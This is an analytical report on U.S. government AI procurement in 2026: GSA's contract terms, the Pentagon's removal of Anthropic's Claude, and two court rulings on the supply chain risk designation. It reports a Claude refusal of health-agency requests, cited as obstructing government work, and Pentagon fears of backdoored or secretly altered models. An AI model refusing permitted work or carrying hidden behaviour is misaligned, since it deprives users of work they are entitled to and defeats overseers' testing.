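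GSA could ease the burden on small firms by getting commitments directly from the main developers and letting contractors rely on them. It could do this through agreements like the one it made with OpenAI in September, which GSA said incorporates its AI terms and offers agencies a 50% discount on usage with no minimum order. A developer would need little more than an email list to keep a standard promise to warn every government reseller of model changes.

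### Bias tests and the power to suspend

The June draft required contractors to ensure that a model was truthful and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". It also barred them from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, standing instructions or other settings. The October text calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

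Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). She thought it reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was. GSA couldn't abandon the principles entirely because the executive order still binds it. Contractors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request.

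An agency can legitimately ask a supplier for accuracy. A model that invents regulations is a bad product, and the agency can measure how often it does so. Ideological neutrality is much harder to measure because people disagree about which answers are neutral, and it has little to do with whether a service is secure or will keep working.

The government also reserves the right to test models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what the last phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to reject a supplier whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks the clause leaves less room for political misuse than earlier drafts did, but still enough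 for an official to pressure a supplier.

Combining the tests with the power to suspend increases that risk. GSA's June proposal let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The October text lets the government suspend use "at any time". Industry won many changes between the two versions, but on suspension GSA gave itself more freedom.

Suspending a model immediately is valuable if attackers have hijacked it or an update has made it dangerous. But an agency that suspends a model it depends on causes its own outage. A safer arrangement would reserve immediate suspension for emergencies and require officials to name a substitute before they suspend a model for any other reason.

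### Who pays for removal

The duty to pay for removal comes from the executive order on bias, although it could also help with continuity. According to PilieroMazza (2026), the June version left the purchasing officer to set a percentage cap. The October text fixes the cap at 25% of the affected order after a termination for cause, that is, for the contractor's failure to meet its obligations.

The firm with the $200,000 order would owe at most $50,000. That could be a serious loss for a ten-person firm, especially if a developer's update caused the failure. It might still not cover the agency's costs. If connecting and testing another tool cost $80,000, the agency would have to pay the remaining $30,000.

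The payment also depends on fault. The agency gets nothing towards a replacement if the developer retires the model on schedule or the agency ends the contract for its own convenience. The provision works mainly as a penalty for breaking the contract, so an agency that wants to be sure it can move to a replacement has to budget for the move.

### Which objections GSA accepted

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, had already welcomed the narrower licence and the better protection of contractors' intellectual property. It still wanted a clearer scope, narrower government ownership of data, a phased start and relief for developers of open-weight models.

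The October text addresses much of this. It excludes a contractor's internal tools if the government neither receives nor uses them. In March, Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) had read the clause as covering any AI a contractor used in its work, which could have included the software it used to draft progress reports. The October text also lets contractors keep software, methods and other materials they developed for several customers, even if they improve those materials while working for the government.

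This last change affects lock-in as well as profits. Government ownership of custom work makes it easier for a new supplier to take over, but a broad ownership claim would discourage firms from bringing their best tools. Under GSA's compromise, the government owns its data and anything made specifically for it, while the contractor keeps the general product. An agency can move its records and custom instructions to another supplier, but it will have to license or rebuild the software around them.

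At a public session in July, Tillipman proposed a test for information that reveals how the government works even when no single record does so. For instance, a sudden rise in an agency's questions about one country's banks could hint at planned sanctions. The October text adopted her proposal, defining such information as "government usage context" in terms very close to hers. She thinks the definition clarifies the line between protecting sensitive information and letting suppliers use what they need to run the product.

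GSA made concessions but kept the clause, which Palantir had asked it to withdraw. The clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, and Mondaq expects this to remain a concern for suppliers that rely on standard agreements. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, acknowledged many improvements but said some provisions could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

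OpenAI's agreement suggests that GSA's terms won't drive away the largest developers, although it predates the October text. Smaller firms have more reason to hesitate. If the ten-person firm can't get the information it needs from the developer, it has to either accept the risk or leave the sale to a company with more influence, which would give the agency one fewer supplier.

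## The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain

In February 2026, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over a term it had insisted on, similar to the licence for "any lawful purpose" that GSA dropped in June. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove the company's products, although Claude had until then been the only frontier model on its classified networks and a war with Iran began the next day.

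### From a $200 million agreement to a removal order

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Military users had been working with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 the Claude Gov policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

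In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a right for the department, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. His AI strategy sought an "AI-first" fighting force, as quoted in Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, and required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would then have broken the department's own rule, and other suppliers could have asked for the same exception.

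Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded emails and draft contract language from December to early March. The emails were polite, but relations were worsening elsewhere. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, a maker of military data software, whether Claude was used in the operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Michael later complained in court papers that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, apparently this one. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

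A defence official told Semafor that the military was starting to see Anthropic's models as a possible supply chain risk (*Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*). Another official told Axios that if the Pentagon cut ties, there would have to be "an orderly replacement".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to the military. Or he might treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

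Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have made Amazon and Google choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest AI partners.

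The formal determinations of 3 March were narrower. Mondaq describes two letters, one under Section 3252 for national security systems and one under FASCSA for information technology more broadly. Both applied only to Pentagon purchasing, so contractors could still use Claude in their other business. The government had never before designated an American company in this way. The talks had not quite ended, and on the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

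On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered military components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. (News reports date her memo 6 March.)

### What each side was defending

The Pentagon had a serious argument about control. A commander planning an operation needs to know that a tool will do its job. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a company that adds its own limits gains influence over military decisions without answering to voters. Someone also has to interpret those limits, perhaps in a hurry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An air defence crew with four minutes to respond to a missile would not have time for that call.

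The Pentagon's dependence on its supplier made this worse. Michael told Fortune (2026) that Pentagon leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they relied on one software provider with no alternative.

Anthropic's best argument was that it knew how its models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) gives the example of social media posts and concealed-carry permits, which the Pentagon can already collect. An analyst would need years to combine such records on millions of people, but a model could do it quickly, so requiring that surveillance be lawful is a weak safeguard.

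Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The reliability argument is a strong reason for a supplier to warn its customer and for the customer to test. It is a weaker reason for a fixed ban, since next year's model may be reliable and the Pentagon can run its own trials. Anthropic also argued that giving up these limits would betray its founding purpose. That can justify declining a sale, which is roughly what the company offered to do.

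The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but not a reason for a contractor to stop using Claude for tasks that neither side disputed, such as summarising maintenance records for a military base. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the department also argued that the uses that worried Anthropic were already prohibited. If so, the department would have given up little by putting the limits in the contract, and the real disagreement was over who would interpret them.

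### The work that depended on Claude

The Pentagon's most important dependence on Anthropic was inside Maven Smart System, its main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude Code. Palantir therefore had to examine each of them and couldn't simply connect a different model.

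MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that analysts called up satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then fed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Some allied governments also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington.

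The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth set his deadline. The Pentagon began replacing an intelligence tool just as its analysts needed it most. It largely chose this timing, because Anthropic had not threatened to leave.

Under Davies' memo, Pentagon purchasing officers had 30 days to notify contractors outside Maven, who had to certify by day 180 that they had stopped using Anthropic's products in military work. In Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), the government contracts lawyer Franklin Turner points out that companies may struggle to show that their software contains no open-source code originating from Anthropic. Software that Claude helped write keeps running without Claude, so removing it costs a great deal without improving continuity.

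The FASCSA rules added shorter deadlines. Firms had three business days to report an affected product, as with DeepSeek, and ten to submit a plan for dealing with it. Those that had never recorded which employees used Claude, and for what, had to find that out first.

### Civilian agencies cut access within days

Trump's order gave a phase-out period to "Agencies like the Department of War". Most civilian agencies didn't wait to find out whether that period applied to them too. The table gives examples from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, with the Pentagon for comparison.

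| Agency | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies | 27 February |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 27 February |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude until further guidance | 3 March |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models from its systems | By the end of that week |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Told teams to pause work that used Claude, and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | Early March |
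| Pentagon | Said it had stopped using Anthropic's products | 5 October |

The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". With a continuity plan, the department would have known both before anyone cut access. There is little public evidence that public services were seriously harmed, which suggests that most civilian offices used Claude for work they could postpone or do another way. The nuclear agency's paused projects are the clearest exception.

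Another reason these agencies moved quickly was the way they used the model. GSA could remove Claude from a menu for many of its customers at once, which nobody could do with Maven.

On 26 March the district court suspended the president's order and the Section 3252 designation but left agencies free to choose other suppliers. Some customers had no reason to return. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

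### Seven months to replace one model

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products being used in the Iran war. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that he was pursuing several language models at once.

A replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Analysts who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong also had to learn this for its successor, because every model makes its own kinds of mistakes. This relearning may be the most dangerous part of switching models during a war.

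OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. By 10 September, 90% of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic's models, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

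The Pentagon missed its deadline. The six months Hegseth had allowed ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in Davies' memo ended on 1 September. The department announced on 5 October, nearly five weeks after the later date, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people told the BBC that analysts had still been using Claude in Maven the week before, including for operations against Iran. Kahn said the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

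The Pentagon hasn't explained the delay. The court's injunction may have reduced the pressure to finish, but it didn't stop the department from moving to other suppliers. Exemptions are another possible reason. Only Davies could grant them, for mission-critical national security work with "no viable alternative", and the unit requesting one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Turner expected a flurry of requests from contractors, but the Pentagon hasn't said how many exemptions it granted, if any.

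Under the same memo, officials had to prioritise removing Anthropic's products from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. That order makes sense if the main fear is sabotage, but the reverse would better protect continuity, because an office would normally practise on its least important systems and move the critical ones last. The exemption would have helped only if Davies granted it before a unit lost a tool it needed.

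No total cost of switching appears to have been published. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and would have to re-engineer products they sold to the military. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon also had to spend staff time, and possibly money, testing several new models and rebuilding workflows that already worked.

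The removal was in some respects an easy test of continuity, because the Pentagon chose the date, Anthropic offered to help, and Anthropic couldn't switch off the military's copies of Claude. Replacing Claude still took more than seven months. If a hosted model had disappeared without notice, analysts could have been without a tool for just as long.

### GenAI.mil and the move to several suppliers

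The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. Joint Base San Antonio describes posters around the building and an email from Hegseth urging everyone to use the platform. All five armed services in the department have since made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Officials had planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok.

The Pentagon announced its partnership with OpenAI for its generative AI portal in February 2026, and ChatGPT Mil became available on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports months of security testing. Starshield AI's Grok for Government arrived the same day. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three products have cleared Impact Level 5 and quotes an official who said the Pentagon wanted to prevent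 "AI vendor lock". The department took more than six months to add a second company's chatbot for unclassified work, about as long as it had allowed for removing Claude from all its systems.

The reported user figures have grown quickly, but they measure different things. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed more than one million unique users after two months. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that about 1.7 million people had ever used the platform by 31 August. Michael was probably citing the number of people who had tried it, since otherwise nearly nine in ten of the people who had ever used it would have been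 using it daily.

The latest figure, published on 24 September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), is more than two million users in a single week. If that figure and the August total are both right, around 300,000 people joined within a month of the new models' arrival. Well over half of the Pentagon's workforce now uses the platform in a busy week.

For ordinary office work, having three suppliers is a clear improvement. If Google withdrew Gemini, a logistics officer could paste the same document into ChatGPT. But the products encourage people to build tools that work in only one of them. ChatGPT Mil offers custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot set up for a repeated task, and Grok offers reusable "playbooks". An office that runs its travel forms through a custom GPT would have to rebuild it to use Grok. The Pentagon could limit this by asking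 offices to keep their instructions and test examples in a format that all three products can use.

GenAI.mil would not have solved the Pentagon's problem in February, because its models are approved for unclassified work and Claude's most important job was on classified systems. The department has since signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and people familiar with its use of AI told the BBC that some military departments have adopted OpenAI's tools more widely. Moving Maven to another model leaves the Pentagon as dependent on Palantir as before. To avoid a repeat of this year's problem, the Pentagon would need to run real Maven tasks on a second model regularly and keep that model approved, even while the first works well.

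### Mythos, the Anthropic model the government still wanted

On 7 April, about a month after the removal order, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

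The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, whose chief information officer had just called Anthropic's AI an unacceptable risk in all the department's systems. It isn't public whether the agency needed or received an exemption. One person told the BBC that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy".

Michael explained the difference in a CNBC interview in May, calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch vulnerabilities. He said the whole government was dealing with it. The distinction makes sense for the dispute over usage limits, since repairing software involves neither autonomous weapons nor surveillance, but it does not fit well with the fear of sabotage. If officials really thought Anthropic might tamper with its models, they would be unlikely to want one searching for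 flaws in the government's most important software.

Officials also disagreed in public. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in early September that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". Michael replied the next day that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. Trump met Amodei twice around the end of that month and called him "great", days before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using the company's products. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

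He repeated the charge on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two uses Anthropic was still refusing in February, so he may have been describing its standard terms. When asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said the Pentagon did not use it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. This denial is narrower than the October statement that all use had ceased, and would not rule out defensive work with Mythos.

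Military contractors still can't plan on Claude's return. An appeals court upheld the FASCSA designation in September, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that companies relying on Anthropic's models for government work still face legal risk and disruption. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

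## Two courts on what counts as a supply chain risk

On 3 March 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, Section 3252 and FASCSA. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California. It had to challenge the FASCSA designation separately in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, because FASCSA challenges go directly to that court. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. The rulings differed partly because the two statutes are worded differently, but the courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same events.

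### Two definitions of the same phrase

Both statutes define "supply chain risk". The table takes Section 3252's wording from the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and FASCSA's from the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
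| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the power protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly, and the data on it |
| Written findings before exclusion | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the kinds of purchasing action the agency may take |
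| Supplier's chance to respond | None required beforehand | Before the decision, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |

The lists of forbidden acts are nearly identical up to the final catch-all, where one uses "subvert" and the other "manipulate". To subvert a system is to undermine it, but people can manipulate things for good reasons, as when a physiotherapist manipulates a stiff joint. The main question in the Washington case was whether "otherwise manipulate" covers every way of controlling a product or only those that resemble sabotage.

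Section 3252 began in the defence act for fiscal 2011. The Pentagon's first instructions for using it, in 2012, described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Congress used broader wording in FASCSA, which it wrote about eight years after section 3252, following the Kaspersky affair.

The safeguards differ too. Section 3252 relies on checks inside the government. These include the consultation, the intelligence under secretary's risk assessment, and a notice to Congress in which the Secretary must explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. FASCSA gives the supplier a chance to object. An agency head can postpone this step for an urgent national security reason, as Hegseth did, but must then hear the supplier as soon as practicable.

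### The four-page memo

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator with Anthropic, wrote the only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation. His four-page memo is dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the designation.

Michael wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors (secret ways into a system) and "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

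He then explained how a manageable business dispute had become an unacceptable threat. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and claimed a role in approving operations. He also said it had used the talks for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

The government abandoned the technical part of the memo during the lawsuit. It did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company has no control over installed copies of Claude. On 17 March Michael still told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration dropped the claim and discussed only model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that access to installed models was not the department's "true concern", and argued instead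 that Anthropic might secretly plant unwanted behaviour in a future model before delivering it. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes Anthropic's reply that this was a designation "in search of a justification".

The second fear is more plausible than the first, because a developer controls how it trains a model. But the Pentagon decides when to install each new version, and it gave the California court no evidence that its own tests would miss such a change. It had also ordered an audit of its existing Anthropic products for malicious software, but did not claim that the audit found any.

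### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on its statutory, free speech and due process claims.

She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as hacking or hidden malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or being stubborn about a contract. If the Secretary could use the label on any company he found too arrogant to trust, the requirement that an exclusion be "necessary" would mean nothing.

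The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the discussion of such measures that the law requires. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that his office had taken over such assessments after a reorganisation, but he did not say that anyone had changed the regulation. The choice of assessor mattered because someone who was not negotiating with Anthropic might have been quicker to ask how its installed models worked.

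On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could then win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found plenty of evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", Michael had complained in a memo about its public statements, and the ban came the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

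The government answered that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term would have led to the same result even if the company had kept quiet. Lin thought the government's own lawyers had undermined this defence by saying that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever rights the contract gave it. In that case, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. The two disputed limits had also been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and raised no supply chain concerns.

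Courts apply a test that gives the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that this test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract when it tried to stop private companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She added that the government would have lost under that test too, because its measures were out of proportion to a hypothetical risk.

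Due process normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work, and it learned the reasons for its designation only after suing. Lin relied partly on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The appeals court said there that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before it lists a company, unless it can show a particular need for speed. Anthropic could have used a reply to correct Michael's mistake about access to installed models. Secrecy was no obstacle to disclosing the evidence, because the government later filed its whole record in public.

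Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no legal basis. She also found that eight civilian agencies, including GSA and the Treasury, acted unlawfully when they cut Anthropic off on the president's order. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president exceeded his constitutional powers. National Law Review reports that the court then granted a permanent injunction. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and buy from another supplier.

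### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit had seemed sympathetic to the Pentagon since April, when it refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war. But the judges agreed to hear the case quickly, and in their *Order* (2026) they asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

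The same three judges decided the case in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The company has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles for matters such as weighing helpfulness against harm.

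CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse, and each refusal denies the customer a use of the product. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas considered such manipulation a "certainty" rather than merely a risk.

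Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he held that FASCSA covers what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. This makes some sense, because an air defence crew whose system fails to respond is in the same danger whether a spy or a well-meaning engineer caused the failure. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

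The majority also accepted that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The Pentagon could have reviewed its systems one by one and kept Claude in those the disputed limits did not affect. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the judges let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over the delay, cost and uncertainty of such a review. They doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic's reputation more than an ordinary termination for the same stated reasons would have, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

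The Pentagon's removal order was a less clean break in practice, because its exemptions and priority systems required a good deal of system-by-system work anyway. This weakens the argument that a review would have been too burdensome.

Anthropic also lost its constitutional claims. The majority held that the Pentagon had told the company its reasons promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest them, which was enough when the government needed to act quickly. The war with Iran had begun three days before the designation, which supports the claim of urgency, although a 180-day removal period fits it poorly. The judges rejected the free speech claim because they found that the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The company had campaigned for AI regulation for years without retaliation.

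### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, though she does not habitually oppose the administration. Shortly before the oral argument in May, according to Law&Crime, she was the only member of another panel who seemed receptive to Hegseth's case against Senator Mark Kelly. But at the argument she told the lawyers, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

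Henderson's dissent deals only with the definition. She applied a common rule that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those named before it. A courthouse ban on "guns, knives and other items", for example, would not cover a pencil. In FASCSA, "otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she limited the phrase to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

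She found support in the history of the law, which showed that Congress was worried about what she called "nefarious actors", such as foreign adversaries who might sabotage government systems. She saw an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product as different from such actors.

Henderson then objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is already certain to manipulate its product, even if the restriction is lawful and the contractor applies it in good faith. Such a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She could not believe that Congress had intended this.

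Her best textual point is that the majority's reading makes the earlier verbs nearly redundant. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate control of a product, it already covers nearly all sabotage, and Congress had no need to mention malice. Her reading has difficulties too, because a supplier can "extract data" without any ill will. Congress also could have copied the narrower wording of Section 3252, but it replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". Those changes favour the majority, although Congress may have chosen "any person" simply to cover criminals and dishonest employees as well as foreign states.

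Because Henderson did not discuss the First Amendment or due process, her dissent does not help Anthropic show that the Pentagon retaliated against it.

### The same events in two courts

| Event | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude refused requests at a health agency | A problem that Anthropic fixed, with no sign of malice | Proof that Anthropic's restrictions can stop government work |
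| An Anthropic executive asked about a military operation | One comment, with no attempt to stop the use | A dispute that left the Pentagon unsure of Claude |
| Anthropic trains future models | A risk shared by many suppliers, which the Pentagon can test for | Enough control over the product to create a covered risk |
| The Pentagon kept negotiating | Inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage | A sign that it was not punishing speech |

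The health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using a commercial version of Claude. Lin noted that nothing in the record suggested the agency suspected malice or disliked how Anthropic resolved the problem. The majority mentioned the agency's trouble more briefly, writing that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the court relied on the refusals even though Anthropic had later resolved them.

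The episode is weak evidence about the models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which Anthropic had adapted for national security work. But it does support the majority's more general point, because the model obstructed the agency even though nobody at Anthropic meant it to. A later fix is also of little use to an office that needs an answer within minutes.

The Anthropic executive's question about the military operation is harder to assess because so little is public. Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, thought the use was wrong or had some other concern. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei had already disclaimed any objection. The D.C. Circuit treated the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation. Lin's account fits the known details better, but a commander could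 still reasonably wonder what Anthropic would do if an executive raised such a question again.

The courts disagreed most about how the two disputed limits worked. In the models the Pentagon was using, the limits were only contractual promises. The majority thought Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce such promises through training. Anthropic could presumably do so in a future model, but if it did so openly, the Pentagon should find the refusals when it tests the model on its planned work. Hiding the refusals would be sabotage, and Lin found no articulable basis for expecting that.

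An honestly made model might still refuse in some rare situation that nobody tested. This is a real danger in wartime, but every supplier's model carries it, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of the same kind.

### What the statutes explain, and what they don't

The two rulings on the definition can both be right, and National Law Review reports that the D.C. Circuit said so itself. The court accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that FASCSA does not require one. A supplier can therefore be a risk under one law and not under the other.

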